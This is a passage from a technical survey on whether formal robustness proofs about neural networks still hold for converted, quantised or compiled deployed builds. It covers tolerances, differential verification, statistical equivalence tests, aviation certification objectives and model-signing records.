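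An attacker chose these images, and ordinary images may well have comfortable margins, but a user can't tell which kind of image a bare verdict concerns. The remedy is to ask the verifier for a margin. Jia and Rinard point out that any verifier can do this if the user edits the last layer's biases. Lowering the bias for label c by 0.01 and then proving that c still wins establishes a lead of more than 0.01 in the original network. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express the same request without an edit to the network. For a two-label classifier, the condition for a counterexample would be:

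```
(assert (<= (- Y[0,0] Y[0,1]) 0.01))
```

Many verifiers already compute a lower bound on the gap and could report it with little extra work. However, a verifier that splits the region usually stops working on each part as soon as that part's bound is positive, so the reported margin may be much smaller than the true one. Very small margins are also unreliable if the verifier rounds. Jia and Rinard allowed 0.000003 for MIPVerify's own numerical error.

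### Tolerances in common use

Conversion tests usually compare outputs with a fixed tolerance, such as NNSmith's 10⁻³ or the 10⁻⁷ that Jajal and colleagues took from PyTorch. They say that no tolerance is well established and that engineers rely on rules of thumb.

The transfer condition gives a better way to choose a tolerance. If two classifiers stayed within 10⁻⁷ of each other throughout a region, any margin above 2 × 10⁻⁷ would be enough. A tolerance of 10⁻³ needs a margin above 0.002. The largest difference in Rane's 32-bit conversions, 0.0045, would need a margin above 0.009. An engineer who knows the margin can set the tolerance just below half of it, which allows harmless rounding but rejects changes that could reverse the verdict.

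Relative tolerances need more care because the difference they allow grows with the outputs. A relative tolerance of 0.001 lets two scores near 50 each move by 0.05, which can remove a lead of 0.1.

### What agreement on samples establishes

A test that stays within its tolerance has measured the difference only on the inputs it used. If two models disagree on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent random inputs all agree is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n. So if n random samples all agree, the engineer can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below about 3/n:

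- 100 samples give a limit of 3%;
- 3,000 samples give 0.1%;
- a million samples give 0.0003%.

The same rule applies to a measured δ. If the largest difference between the models' outputs in 3,000 random samples is 0.001, then with 95% confidence the outputs differ by more than that on at most about 0.1% of inputs. The rule doesn't limit how large the difference can be on those inputs.

This result is useful for typical inputs but very weak for the worst input, which is what a verifier's proof concerns. Suppose a score adds up 784 pixels with weights of 1 or −1, and each pixel may change by 0.01. An attacker who chooses the direction of every change can shift the score by 7.84. If each pixel moves up or down at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.28. Even in a million random trials, the largest shift would probably be only about 1.4.

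The samples also have to come from the region the verifier examined. A limit of 0.1% for ordinary photographs doesn't apply to the small region around one photograph.

### A proved limit on rounding

The lead that Murray requires is the region's radius multiplied by a limit on how fast the lead can change, plus a rounding bound. The rounding bound is an example of a δ proved for a whole region.

Murray's altered networks show why the margin alone isn't enough to tell whether a verdict carries over. Murray added 1,000,000 to every value leaving the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and adjusted the next layer's biases to subtract the effect. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, so the margins stay nearly the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, the huge intermediate values make the rounding error about a million times larger.

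Proved bounds can also be too pessimistic to use. Murray compared the new certifier with GPUPoly, part of an older toolkit that also accounts for rounding. On four of the five image classifiers tested, GPUPoly certified almost nothing because of its allowance for 32-bit rounding. *TAO* (2025) calls bounding the whole computation impractical for deep models and instead bounds the rounding error within each operator. Those bounds work well for detecting a swapped model or undeclared quantisation, but they don't provide the δ that the transfer condition needs.

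### Proving that two networks stay close

Besides rounding, quantisation and pruning can make two models differ by changing the weights. Equivalence verifiers were built to bound the effect of such changes. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) introduced the main idea, differential verification, which aims to prove that the outputs of two networks with the same structure but different weights never differ by more than a chosen amount within an input region.

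Bounding each network's output separately and subtracting the ranges gives a poor bound on their difference, because it ignores that both networks receive the same input. In the paper's example, one network computes 2.1x, the other computes 2x, and x ranges from −1 to 1. The separate ranges are [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2], so subtraction allows a difference of up to 4.1. The true difference is 0.1x, which never exceeds 0.1.

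ReluDiff instead moves through both networks together and tracks the difference at each pair of matching units. If the units receive x and x′ and have weights w and w′, the difference after multiplication is

w′x′ − wx = w′(x′ − x) + (w′ − w)x.

The first term passes on the difference from the previous layer, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight. At the first layer x′ = x, so the first term is zero and the example gives 0.1x. ReLU can't enlarge the difference between two values, which helps keep the bound small in later layers. If the final bound is still too large, ReluDiff splits the region along the input that seems to affect the difference most.

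Ordinary verifiers struggle to compare two networks that have been combined into one. Paulsen and colleagues asked two leading tools of the time to prove that a network equals itself. One couldn't do it, and the other ran out of time after several hours. Their own tool, ReluDiff, took less than a second. On 842 problems involving collision avoidance, handwritten digits and human activity recognition, ReluDiff proved 745, while no other tool proved more than 413.

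*NeuroDiff* (2020), its successor, uses tighter approximations. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, then developed VeryDiff, which represents the difference as a zonotope. This is a shape that records how several quantities vary together, so it loses less information than separate intervals. Each problem in the table asks whether a network and its pruned version stay close throughout one input region, and the figures show how many problems each tool proved:

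| Tool | Collision avoidance | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 352 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 175 |
| Marabou | 110 | 10 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 0 |

In a separate comparison, VeryDiff proved 169 problems of the first kind and 457 of the second, while NeuroDiff proved 121 and 410. General verifiers have improved since 2020, and α,β-CROWN was better than VeryDiff at finding counterexamples on the digit networks. VeryDiff's advantage may shrink when the weights differ more.

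### Close outputs and equal labels

Teuber and colleagues also studied whether two classifiers always choose the same label. Close outputs don't guarantee this, because a tiny difference can change the label when the top two scores are nearly tied. Tracking the difference between the networks slowed VeryDiff down without helping it prove that the labels always match. No known algorithm can quickly decide every instance of either kind of equivalence, whether close outputs or matching labels.

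They solve this by requiring equal labels only where the original network is confident. If its softmax probability for a label is at least 0.9, that label's score exceeds every other score by at least about 2.2, as in the earlier softmax example. By the transfer condition, the second network must then choose the same label if each of its scores is within 1.1 of the original's. On networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, VeryDiff proved 77 properties of this kind and α,β-CROWN proved 18.

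This property makes sense for a pruned network, which will almost certainly disagree with the original somewhere. Transferring an existing proof is easier because the verifier has already established a margin throughout the region, so a bound on the difference between the two models' outputs is enough.

### How far equivalence verifiers reach

Recent work covers more kinds of change, though still mostly in small networks. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) bounds the difference between a ReLU network and its quantised version, including the effects of rounding and clamping. The paper tests its approach on ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights each. In the two smallest regions tested, its more precise method gave bounds 70–85% narrower on average than those of an earlier tool, QEBVerif, in its symbolic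 mode. In larger regions, QEBVerif's bounds were narrower, possibly because the new method analyses the two networks separately before subtracting the results.

The method assumes quantisation scales that are powers of two. ONNX Runtime and chip compilers often use other scales, so the method's bounds apply to a product only if the product's arithmetic matches the arithmetic the method assumes.

*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to networks whose activation functions have been replaced by polynomials so that they can run on encrypted data. The same approach might help with deployed code that approximates exp or tanh by a polynomial.

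Graph rewrites are difficult for these tools because fusing layers removes the one-to-one match between the two networks' layers. *SimCert* (2026), which gives probabilistic guarantees for compressed networks, restores the match by replacing pruned units with zeros. Batch normalisation folded into a convolution needs a different approach, such as folding it in both networks before comparing them.

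Another option is to prove that the rewrite preserves the function. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes Emerge, which groups nodes from both graphs that compute the same result. It then applies rewrite rules to enlarge the groups until the two outputs are in the same group. The method works on models far too large for the other tools, but it doesn't produce a numerical bound, so the engineer still has to allow for rounding. Results from ReluDiff and VeryDiff need the same allowance because both tools treat the networks as functions of real numbers.

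### A statistical guarantee for compiled models

For larger networks, a well-designed sampling test may be the best evidence available. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents one for compiler-optimised models. It starts from the problem that a clean test result can easily mislead. If two versions of a model disagree on 1% of inputs, a test of 100 random inputs will find no disagreement about 37% of the time.

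ProCerDCL draws random inputs, usually from a small region around a chosen image, and compares the label from the original model with the label from the compiled one. The user sets an acceptable disagreement rate θ, a separation η and a maximum risk of error. The test then gives one of three answers:

- YES means that the rate is at most θ.
- NO means that the rate is above θ + η.
- NONE means that the evidence supports neither conclusion.

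The chance of a wrong YES is at most the chosen risk, typically 1%, and the same limit applies to a wrong NO. The test can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Checking the results repeatedly would otherwise raise the chance of a wrong answer, so ProCerDCL uses wider confidence limits to compensate.

Li and colleagues tested 20 inputs on each of 21 image-classification tasks, with two compilers, TorchInductor and TensorRT. At a θ of 0.1%, the 840 tests gave 817 YES answers, 19 NONE and four NO. The median test used 13,312 random inputs, while the simple 3/n rule would require about 3,000. Some of the extra inputs are needed to lower the risk of error and to allow for repeated looks at the results. Across the whole study, the models had between 60,000 and 80 million parameters, far more than an ACAS Xu network.

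The guarantee requires that the samples be independent and that each model always give the same answer to the same input. The second condition can fail because TensorRT chooses different kernels for different batch sizes, so the guarantee applies only to the batch size tested. When Li and colleagues ran inputs one at a time instead of in batches of 256, one digit classifier changed four of its 25,088 decisions.

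They also changed one layer's weights on purpose to imitate a compiler fault. The table gives the number of changed labels among 1,000 ordinary test images, and ProCerDCL's answers for 30 images at a θ of 0.1%:

| Relative size of fault | Changed labels | YES | NONE | NO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0 | 26 | 4 | 0 |
| 20% | 1 | 9 | 5 | 16 |
| 120% | 18 | 7 | 0 | 23 |

ProCerDCL is much more sensitive than the ordinary test set, but it still accepted most images with the 2% fault because that fault rarely changes a label. A smaller θ would catch the fault but require more samples.

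The result also depends on which input region is checked. Li and colleagues reproduced two real faults in Torch-TensorRT, which connects PyTorch to TensorRT. In one, the compiled model used the nearest pixel where it should have blended neighbouring pixels, and ProCerDCL rejected it on all 30 images. The other, in an attention layer, changed 1,942 of 10,000 ordinary predictions, but ProCerDCL accepted the compiled model on three of 30 images because the fault didn't affect the regions around them. Ordinary testing would also have found both faults.

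Suppose a verifier has proved that a label never changes in a region, and ProCerDCL gives a YES at 0.1% for the same region. If the reference model computes the verified function, the deployed build gives the proved label on at least 99.9% of random inputs there, with at most a 1% risk that this conclusion is wrong. This guards well against random sensor noise but not against an attacker, who can search for inputs in the remaining 0.1%.

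### An error budget for an aircraft-weight estimator

Valot and colleagues derive the allowed difference from accuracy requirements instead of a proved margin. The designer sets a limit R for each measure of accuracy. The trained model must beat R by a reserve g, and the implementation may be worse than the trained model by up to g. The engineer then calculates ε, the largest change in any output that would worsen the measure by no more than g.

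Valot and colleagues' helicopter-weight estimator had a mean absolute error of 0.053, and the designer allowed up to 0.07. If no output changes by more than ε, the mean absolute error can't rise by more than ε, so this measure allows an ε of up to 0.017. The strictest measure was R², the share of the variation in true weight that the estimates explain. The model's R² was 0.841 and the minimum was 0.83, from which they derived an ε of 0.008.

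| Version | Largest change on 4,288 test samples | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit C code on the avionics processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| FP16 | 0.003 | Yes |
| BF16 | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No |

The result for the C code is strong because the comparison was with the original Keras model and so covered every step between the two. Those steps included changing the ONNX file to suit the code generators and rebuilding the LSTM layers by hand in Scade. A serious mistake in either step would probably have caused a difference far larger than 0.0000007.

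The limit of 0.008 is less secure, because its formula uses the model's average error, in which positive and negative errors cancel. The formula can therefore underestimate the worst case. Suppose a model is wrong by 0.1 on one sample and by −0.1 on another, for an average error of zero. If the implementation makes both errors larger by 0.01, the mean squared error rises by 0.0021, but the formula gives a rise of only 0.0001. A safe version would use the mean absolute error. With the published figures, that reduces the allowed change from 0.008 to about 0.003. The C code still passes easily, but FP16 would be borderline.

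For their second network, which estimates loads on the aircraft, Valot and colleagues mark BF16 as a failure, although they report a largest change of 0.01 and a limit of 0.015. The printed change may be missing a digit that would put it over the limit.

Even with a correct formula, this method protects accuracy on the test set, not properties proved for a region. Suppose a verifier proves that the weight estimate stays at least 0.001 above a safety limit throughout a region. An implementation that lowers the estimate by 0.005 is within the budget of 0.008, but it could take the estimate 0.004 below the limit. To preserve this property, ε would have to be less than 0.001.

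The test set may also contain few or no inputs from that region. If the 4,288 samples were independent and typical of flight, the 3/n rule would limit larger changes to about 0.07% of similar inputs, but it wouldn't give a limit for that region alone. Valot and colleagues acknowledge that they only sampled the difference, and suggest proving the bound ε, or limiting the probability of exceeding it, as future work. The measured change was 0.0000007, so even a cautious proof that gave a bound 1,000 times larger would preserve a margin of 0.001.

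## What do certification standards require of the translation steps?

Valot and colleagues designed their error budget to meet draft aircraft guidance, which has the most explicit requirements for translating a model. The first relevant document, ED-324, is a process standard for aeronautical products that use AI. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, is writing it jointly with SAE International, which calls it ARP6983. The second is a concept paper in which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists the objectives it expects applicants to meet.

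### Two V-cycles and three artefacts

Aircraft developers traditionally follow a V-shaped process. They work down from requirements to design to code, then back up, testing each level against the matching requirements. This suits code written from requirements, but a network learns its behaviour from data. Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021) describes a W-shaped alternative from their joint project the year before. In the first V, developers prepare the data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they implement the trained model on the target hardware and verify it again.

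ED-324 uses the same shape. Valot and colleagues describe three artefacts that carry the model through it:

| Artefact | What it is | Function it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Training framework model | The trained model in the internal form of a framework such as PyTorch | f_T |
| Machine learning model description | A lasting, unambiguous specification, without training details such as the learning rate | f_O, if the description is an ONNX file |
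| Target model | The implemented model together with the hardware, software and settings that run it | f_D |

Including the platform in the target model is sensible because Shin's 8-bit ResNet-50 produced different outputs on different chips. By this definition, each chip had a different target model.

The description links the two Vs. If the toy network's description contains the "+ 1" and the C program omits it, the team can tell that the program is wrong without checking the PyTorch model. But a program that follows the description faithfully would also reproduce any mistake the exporter made in it. The team therefore also has to compare the target model with the trained one, and Valot and colleagues describe the final verification as this comparison.

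None of the three artefacts is f_V, the verifier's copy of the network, so a team that offers a formal proof as evidence has to justify the verifier's import step separately. Aviation's tool qualification rules perhaps cover this step, and they may apply to exporters too.

An ONNX file alone may not be a sufficient description. Valot and colleagues interpret ED-324 as requiring the description to define every operator, and the rules for combining operators, unambiguously. ONNX's documentation leaves gaps, so a strict assessor could also ask for precise operator specifications, such as those from SONNX.

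Gauffriau and colleagues, who worked from an earlier draft, list further requirements. Developers must know in advance which processor runs each part of the network and when. A person must be able to trace the generated code back to the exported model. Developers must also be able to calculate the code's longest running time, so memory use and the order of operations must be fixed. These conditions would be harder to meet with a runtime that assigns work to processors while running than with generated C code. They mainly concern timing and traceability, but fixing the order of operations also removes one cause of rounding differences.

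### The status of ED-324 and EASA's rules

EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. The working group's page at EUROCAE gave a publication target of 31 December 2025, but by April EUROCAE (2026) was aiming for the third quarter of 2026. EUROCAE's (2026) annual report, published in June, still listed the standard as under development. No announcement of a final version seems to have followed, so a supplier who claims to follow ED-324 should state which draft or edition it used.

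EASA is also writing formal rules under task RMT.0742. In the task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA presents it as a response to the section of the EU AI Act on high-risk systems. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation. EUROCAE reports that EASA acknowledges the draft of ED-324 in the first proposal, which makes it more likely that following the standard will eventually count as an accepted way to comply.

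Until those rules are final, the concept paper is the regulator's most specific guidance. Its current version, Issue 02, is dated 6 March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). EASA doesn't regard it as definitive guidance, but may apply it to individual certification projects. In June 2026, EASA released for comment a proposed Issue 03 that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation (EASA, 2026). The objectives described here come from Issue 02, and a later issue may reword or renumber them.

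The guidance also excludes the most critical functions. EASA will at first accept only AI components that contain nothing at assurance level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, or level B, the next most serious category. ED-324 has a similar limit, according to Valot and colleagues. A manufacturer who also wants approval in the United States faces a second set of expectations. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, call the American and European approaches complementary but, for now, different.

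### Describing the model and every change to it

The concept paper divides the path from trained model to product into numbered objectives. These bear most directly on translation:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| LM-15 | Record a description of the trained model |
| IMP-01 | Set requirements for the implementation, including conversion, optimisation and tolerances |
| IMP-02 | Validate the description and those requirements |
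| IMP-04 | Identify every transformation after training, check its effect, and identify the tools and hardware it needs |
| IMP-05 | Develop the software and hardware under suitable assurance processes |
| IMP-06 | Verify that no transformation has harmed the model's defined properties |
| IMP-07 | Assess differences between the training platform and the one used to verify the implemented model |

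IMP-04 covers the export to ONNX, a change of opset, a pass through the ONNX Simplifier and any manual edits. It presumably also covers the rewrites that ONNX Runtime applies when it loads a file. Some of these steps are easy to miss, so an applicant has to find out what each tool does by default in order to list them all.

EASA suggests that the applicant confirm, for each conversion step, that "no impact on the model behaviour is foreseen". For each optimisation step, the applicant confirms the same thing but takes into account the tolerances set under IMP-01. Read literally, this gives conversion no tolerance, and even Rane's clean 32-bit conversions changed some scores slightly. EASA probably doesn't intend this, since IMP-01 calls for tolerances on the difference between the implemented and trained models' outputs in general.

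The word "foreseen" also weakens the requirement. Nobody foresaw most of the exporter faults that Jajal and colleagues collected, so the confirmation should be based on a test or a proof, not just on the engineer's expectations.

Developers may make optimisations at this stage only if they don't affect the model's behaviour or performance. They must make any others in the learning process and verify the changed model there. EASA gives two examples of optimisations that may be allowable, and both can change numerical values.

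The first is a family of fast convolution methods called Winograd algorithms. Suppose a filter with weights g0, g1 and g2 slides along four inputs, d0 to d3, and produces two results. The direct method needs six multiplications. Winograd's needs four, because it combines inputs and weights beforehand and shares products between the results. The first result should be d0g0 + d1g1 + d2g2, and the method computes it as

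(d0 − d2)g0 + (d1 + d2)(g0 + g1 + g2)/2 + (d2 − d1)(g0 − g1 + g2)/2.

The two expressions are equal for real numbers but can give different results when a machine rounds. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, the weights are 1, 0 and 0, and the inputs are d0 = 1.23, d1 = 0 and d2 = 100. The direct method returns 1.23. Winograd's method rounds d0 − d2 to −98.8, adds 50 twice and returns 1.2.

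The second example, the choice of arithmetic (such as fixed point), can have a much larger effect, as Rane's 8-bit conversions showed. Applicants therefore shouldn't read it as general permission to quantise after verification. The team must either show that the quantised network stays within the tolerances or send it back and verify it as a new model. For a formally verified property, verifying it as a new model is usually safer.

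### Reusing evidence from before implementation

IMP-06 determines whether a proof about the trained model can count towards approval of the product. The applicant first lists the properties that implementation should preserve, then verifies that no transformation "has adversely altered" them. EASA mentions three possible methods: analysing the implementation, getting the same results on the same test data, and formal methods. In its more detailed advice, EASA expects specialised methods, such as formal ones, to be necessary, so matching test results alone seem unlikely to be enough.

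IMP-06 protects only the properties on the list. If the toy network's list contained only average accuracy, a build could violate y > 0.25 in a corner of the square and still comply. A team with a proof should list the proved property, the region it covers and the proved margin.

IMP-07 requires the applicant to assess differences between the platforms, such as a change of mathematical library or machine-learning framework. EASA waives this objective if the applicant verifies all the model's properties on the target platform.

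Opinions differ on how much of the earlier work the applicant has to repeat. Valot and colleagues argue that if the target model preserves the description's semantics, nobody needs to repeat the first V's verification on it. The concept paper calls for more repetition. Its objectives IMP-08 to IMP-10 cover the performance, stability and robustness of the implemented model, all of which the applicant has already checked on the trained model. IMP-11 adds tests on the target platform, including some with the real sensor interfaces or representative ones.

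The disagreement may not matter much for ordinary tests, because a team can rerun its test cases on the target with modest effort. It matters more for proofs, which the team usually can't repeat on the target because no available verifier can reason about most vendor-compiled engines. EASA calls formal methods a promising way to show the robustness of the trained model, though so far only around individual inputs, and doesn't mention them under the matching objective for the implemented model. A proof therefore fits most naturally into the first V. To use it in the second, the team needs the transfer condition, with a bound on the difference between f_V and f_D.

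EASA expects existing software and hardware guidance to satisfy much of IMP-05, but says that guidance doesn't account for features of graphics processors such as non-deterministic pipelining. An applicant who deploys a TensorRT engine would have to agree on an approach with the regulator even if the engine's outputs closely matched the trained model's.

### The safety assessment should use the deployed build's results

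Objective SA-01 requires a safety assessment of every subsystem that uses AI. Where the assessment needs numbers, EASA wants the performance measures to give a cautious estimate of how often the AI component will fail. Suppose the trained model misses an obstacle in two of 1,000 test images and the quantised build misses one in three of 1,000. The assessment has to use the second figure, because only the build flies. Under IMP-08, the applicant also has to explain the difference. (The text under SA-01 cites IMP-06 as the source of the implemented model's performance figures, which looks like a numbering mistake.)

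In SA-01, EASA also asks applicants to sort sources of uncertainty into aleatory and epistemic. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the data, such as sensor noise. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as a lack of training images taken in fog. A translation fault doesn't fit either category well, because a wrong padding setting gives the same wrong answer every time and more training data won't correct it. Translation faults fit better in the list of failure modes and detection methods that EASA requests separately.

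Under another part of SA-01, EASA expects the system to detect inputs outside the conditions for which the component was designed and to keep operating safely. Detection is fairly easy for a network with a few numerical inputs and much harder for one that takes images. A monitor that detects such inputs could also check whether an input lies inside the region that a proof covers, but it would have to use the same units and scaling as the property.

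### Exact replication or preserved properties

Semantics preservation can be interpreted strictly or more loosely. In 2023, Gauffriau and colleagues took the draft standard to mean that the trained model's execution "should be exactly reproduced on the embedded target". In 2025, Valot and colleagues required only that the target model still meet every performance limit that the trained model met, which allows small differences in the outputs.

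The strict reading avoids arguments about tolerances and about which properties to list, because any difference counts as a fault. If f_D equals f_T for every input, every property of the trained model carries over, including those that nobody wrote down. Exact comparison would also expose small mistakes, such as the Gelu mix-up, that a loose tolerance hides.

Reproducing the training framework's results exactly would also take a lot of effort. Valot and colleagues point out that developers would have to determine how the framework computes each result and rebuild that computation on the target. The work would apply to only one version of the framework, and frameworks change often. There may not be a single result to reproduce, since Jia and Rinard found that PyTorch can compute a convolution in five ways that round differently.

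Exact replication does not make every proof valid for the product either. If a verifier ignores rounding, the trained and deployed models can produce bit-identical outputs and still both violate the property that the verifier proved. In Manino and colleagues' example, the C code for SoftSign would still decrease at one point even if another chip reproduced its behavior exactly.

Valot and colleagues define bit-accurate replication as identical outputs on every sample in a dataset, which does not guarantee identical outputs on other inputs. If export fixed a branch to one path, the model would still pass as long as no sample needed the other path. Establishing equality for all inputs requires an argument about the operations, their order and their rounding.

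The looser reading lets developers choose cheaper chips and smaller number formats. It also lets them choose how precisely to describe the arithmetic. A more detailed description leaves less room for the outputs to differ, so the trained model needs a smaller accuracy reserve, but the description takes more work to write and implement.

In exchange, the team has to list the properties, derive a tolerance for each and show that the target stays within it. The last step is the hardest, since Valot and colleagues measured the difference only on test samples. The choice of properties is also a weak point, because if the list contains only accuracy limits, the target can meet them even when many of its decisions have changed.

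The concept paper fits the looser reading better, because IMP-01 explicitly allows tolerances and IMP-06 forbids only harmful changes to defined properties. Exact replication is one way to comply, but it isn't required. Valot and colleagues say ED-324's objectives are also open to interpretation, which lets applicants choose a method but means two assessors could demand quite different evidence.

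For a network with a formal proof, combining the two readings seems best. The team would write a description that fixes the number types, the order of operations and the rounding, and show that it differs from the verified function by no more than a tolerance taken from the proved margin. The team would then require the target to reproduce the description exactly. This is realistic for C code on a simple processor, and for integer arithmetic if the description includes the rescaling step that caused Shin's mismatches. For most graphics processors, the team would probably have to accept a tolerance between the target and the description as well.

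### Road vehicles and general AI standards

Outside aviation, three international documents are relevant. ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI safety in road vehicles, and the ISO/IEC 22440 drafts cover functional safety and AI systems more generally.

A car maker's supplier can use a good method to prove robustness but apply it to a file that the product doesn't use, such as the 32-bit version of a pedestrian detector that the chip's compiler later quantises. A claim of conformity with any of these documents is therefore good evidence about the product only if it identifies the model the supplier analysed and the build the car maker installed, and explains why the result for the model also holds for the build.

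## What evidence can link the verified network to the deployed one?

A supplier has to show which files the verifier, compiler and product used, and that every program that translated one of those files preserved the function the network computes. Widely used cryptographic tools can identify the files. Evidence about the translations is more scattered, and several of the most useful checks are proposals that few teams seem to run.

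### Hashes identify files, not functions

SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a hash. Changing a single weight in an ONNX file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same hash. If the verification report and the build record list the same hash, the verifier and the compiler read the same file.

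However, a hash doesn't depend on what the file computes. Merging the last two nodes of the toy network into one Gemm node changes the hash but not the function. Conversely, a verifier and a runtime can load the same file and compute different functions, for example if one of them treats SAME_UPPER as SAME_LOWER. Comparing the hash of a compiled engine with the hash of the ONNX file it came from proves nothing, because the two hashes have no useful relation.

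Hashes occasionally expose a translation fault. The robot-arm exports labelled "INT8" and "FP16" were byte-for-byte identical, so their hashes would have matched when they should have differed.

A list of hashes is only as trustworthy as its source, so suppliers sign it. The signer computes a signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. Two months later, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) described a standard signature format in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

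An OMS signature file contains a manifest, which lists every file in a bundle with its hash, and one signature covering the whole list. If somebody swaps a weight file or edits a configuration file, the signature check fails. The signature file is separate from the model files, so signing doesn't alter the model. Teams can use company certificates, plain key pairs, or Sigstore, which spares them from managing keys. *model-signing 1.1.1*, a later release of the tool, still stores signatures as Sigstore bundles. NVIDIA uses OMS to sign all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, so signing model files counts as established practice.

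### What to put in the manifest

For a verified network, the manifest should cover much more than the model:

| Item | What can happen if the record omits it |
|---|---|
| ONNX file and any external weight files | Somebody replaces the weights while the .onnx file's hash stays the same |
| Property file and the command that started the verifier | Nobody can tell which model the proof concerns |
| Preprocessing code and scaling constants | The product scales its inputs differently from the property |
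| Opset, and the versions and settings of the exporter and optimiser | Nobody can repeat the export or tell which known faults might affect it |
| Version and settings of the verifier | A repeat of the proof loads the model differently |
| Optimised graph, calibration data and final binary | The product runs a build that nobody tested |

The command matters because, as Roy and colleagues explain, a VNN-LIB 2.0 query doesn't identify the model file.

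OMS can already cover every item here that is a file. It also has an optional section for custom fields, but Maruseac and colleagues described support for it as still to come. In the meantime, a team can write the versions and settings in a text file and sign it with the other files.

A signed folder still doesn't record which file was generated from which. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for securing software supply chains, distinguishes a signature on a file from an attestation, which is a signed statement about the file. For example, an export service could attest that PyTorch 2.9, with specified settings, converted model A into ONNX file B.

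People are still working out how such statements should fit together. In a GitHub issue, ralphbean noted that model signatures, build records and component lists can all be attestations, and asked whether the model signature should include hashes of the others. Sharif proposes a chain of signed statements, one for each stage from training data to the model's outputs, with each statement referring to the stage before. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which is a discussion document, not a standard.

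Even a complete chain of attestations only records which programs ran. If the exporter fixed a branch that should depend on the input, the attestation would be as valid as one for a correct export. An assessor can still check the record by repeating the export with the same versions and settings and comparing hashes. This requires an exporter that always writes the same bytes, and it won't work for TensorRT engines, which can differ from build to build.

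### Asking the verifier about a single input

An engineer can check what the verifier loaded by giving it a region that contains only one input. The lower and upper bounds on each coordinate of that input are equal, so the bounds on each output should also be equal, apart from rounding. The engineer then compares these output bounds with ONNX Runtime's output for the same input. For the toy network at (1, 0), the bounds and the ONNX Runtime output should all be 1. If the verifier's loader had dropped the "+ 1", its bounds would both be 0.

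This check doesn't require access to the verifier's code. ONNX Runtime returns 2 for the toy network at (0, 1), so the engineer can write a query that looks for any other answer:

```
(assert (== X[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (== X[0,1] 1.0))
(assert (or (<= Y[0,0] 1.999) (>= Y[0,0] 2.001)))
```

The verifier should report UNSAT, because no counterexample exists. The engineer should then ask for an output between 1.999 and 2.001, which the verifier should find. Without that query, a verifier that misread the input conditions as contradictory would pass, since it would report UNSAT for every query.

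Some inputs don't reveal a translation error. Suppose the loader skipped both ReLUs. At (1, 0), both ReLUs would receive 1, so the faulty copy still returns the right answer. At (0, 1), one would receive −1, and the faulty copy returns 3 instead of 2. A good set of inputs therefore gives each ReLU both positive and negative values, and gives each pooling window unequal values.

An input of all zeros is a particularly poor test. In the earlier batch-normalisation example, the output is 0 with either value of ε, so the test can't detect the wrong one. The forum post *ONNX vs Torch Output Mismatch* describes a similar problem with an exported convolutional network, whose outputs matched PyTorch's, with tolerances of 10⁻⁵, on zeros, ones and random numbers from 0 to 1, but not on real data with a wider range. The cause may have been ordinary rounding on a graphics processor, but tests on the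 simpler inputs missed the difference.

The engineer should also have the verifier compute bounds, not just run the network. In the average-pooling fault, the bound calculation ignored the window's step size, and an ordinary run of the loaded model could still have been correct. The converter that α,β-CROWN uses has a debugging option that compares each intermediate value with ONNX Runtime's. This helps locate a wrong node, but it tests only the conversion to PyTorch, not the bound calculation that follows.

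Testing a verifier on single inputs doesn't reveal mistakes in how it approximates curved functions or splits regions, because it doesn't have to do either when every interval has zero width. Comparing sampled outputs with the bounds for a wider region, as ACT does, tests some of these steps.

### Writing the verifier's copy back to ONNX

If a verifier can save its internal copy of the network as an ONNX file, an engineer can run the original and the saved copy in the same runtime on millions of inputs, which is much faster than querying the verifier for each one. The two files rarely match node by node, because the verifier may have merged or reordered operations. For a small network, an equivalence verifier could replace these tests and bound the difference between the two networks' outputs over a whole region of inputs.

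CAISAR can already write ONNX files, though only for the operators its own format supports. For α,β-CROWN, an engineer could export the internal PyTorch model, but a mismatch might then come from PyTorch's exporter.

This check can miss an error that the reading and writing code share. If both swap SAME_UPPER and SAME_LOWER, the mistakes cancel and the saved file looks correct, although the verifier uses the wrong padding. The check can also miss an attribute that the copy stores correctly but the bound calculation ignores. Single-input queries can catch both kinds of error, so they complement this check. None of the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce mentions comparing a saved copy with the original, so this check is still a proposal.

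### Replaying counterexamples

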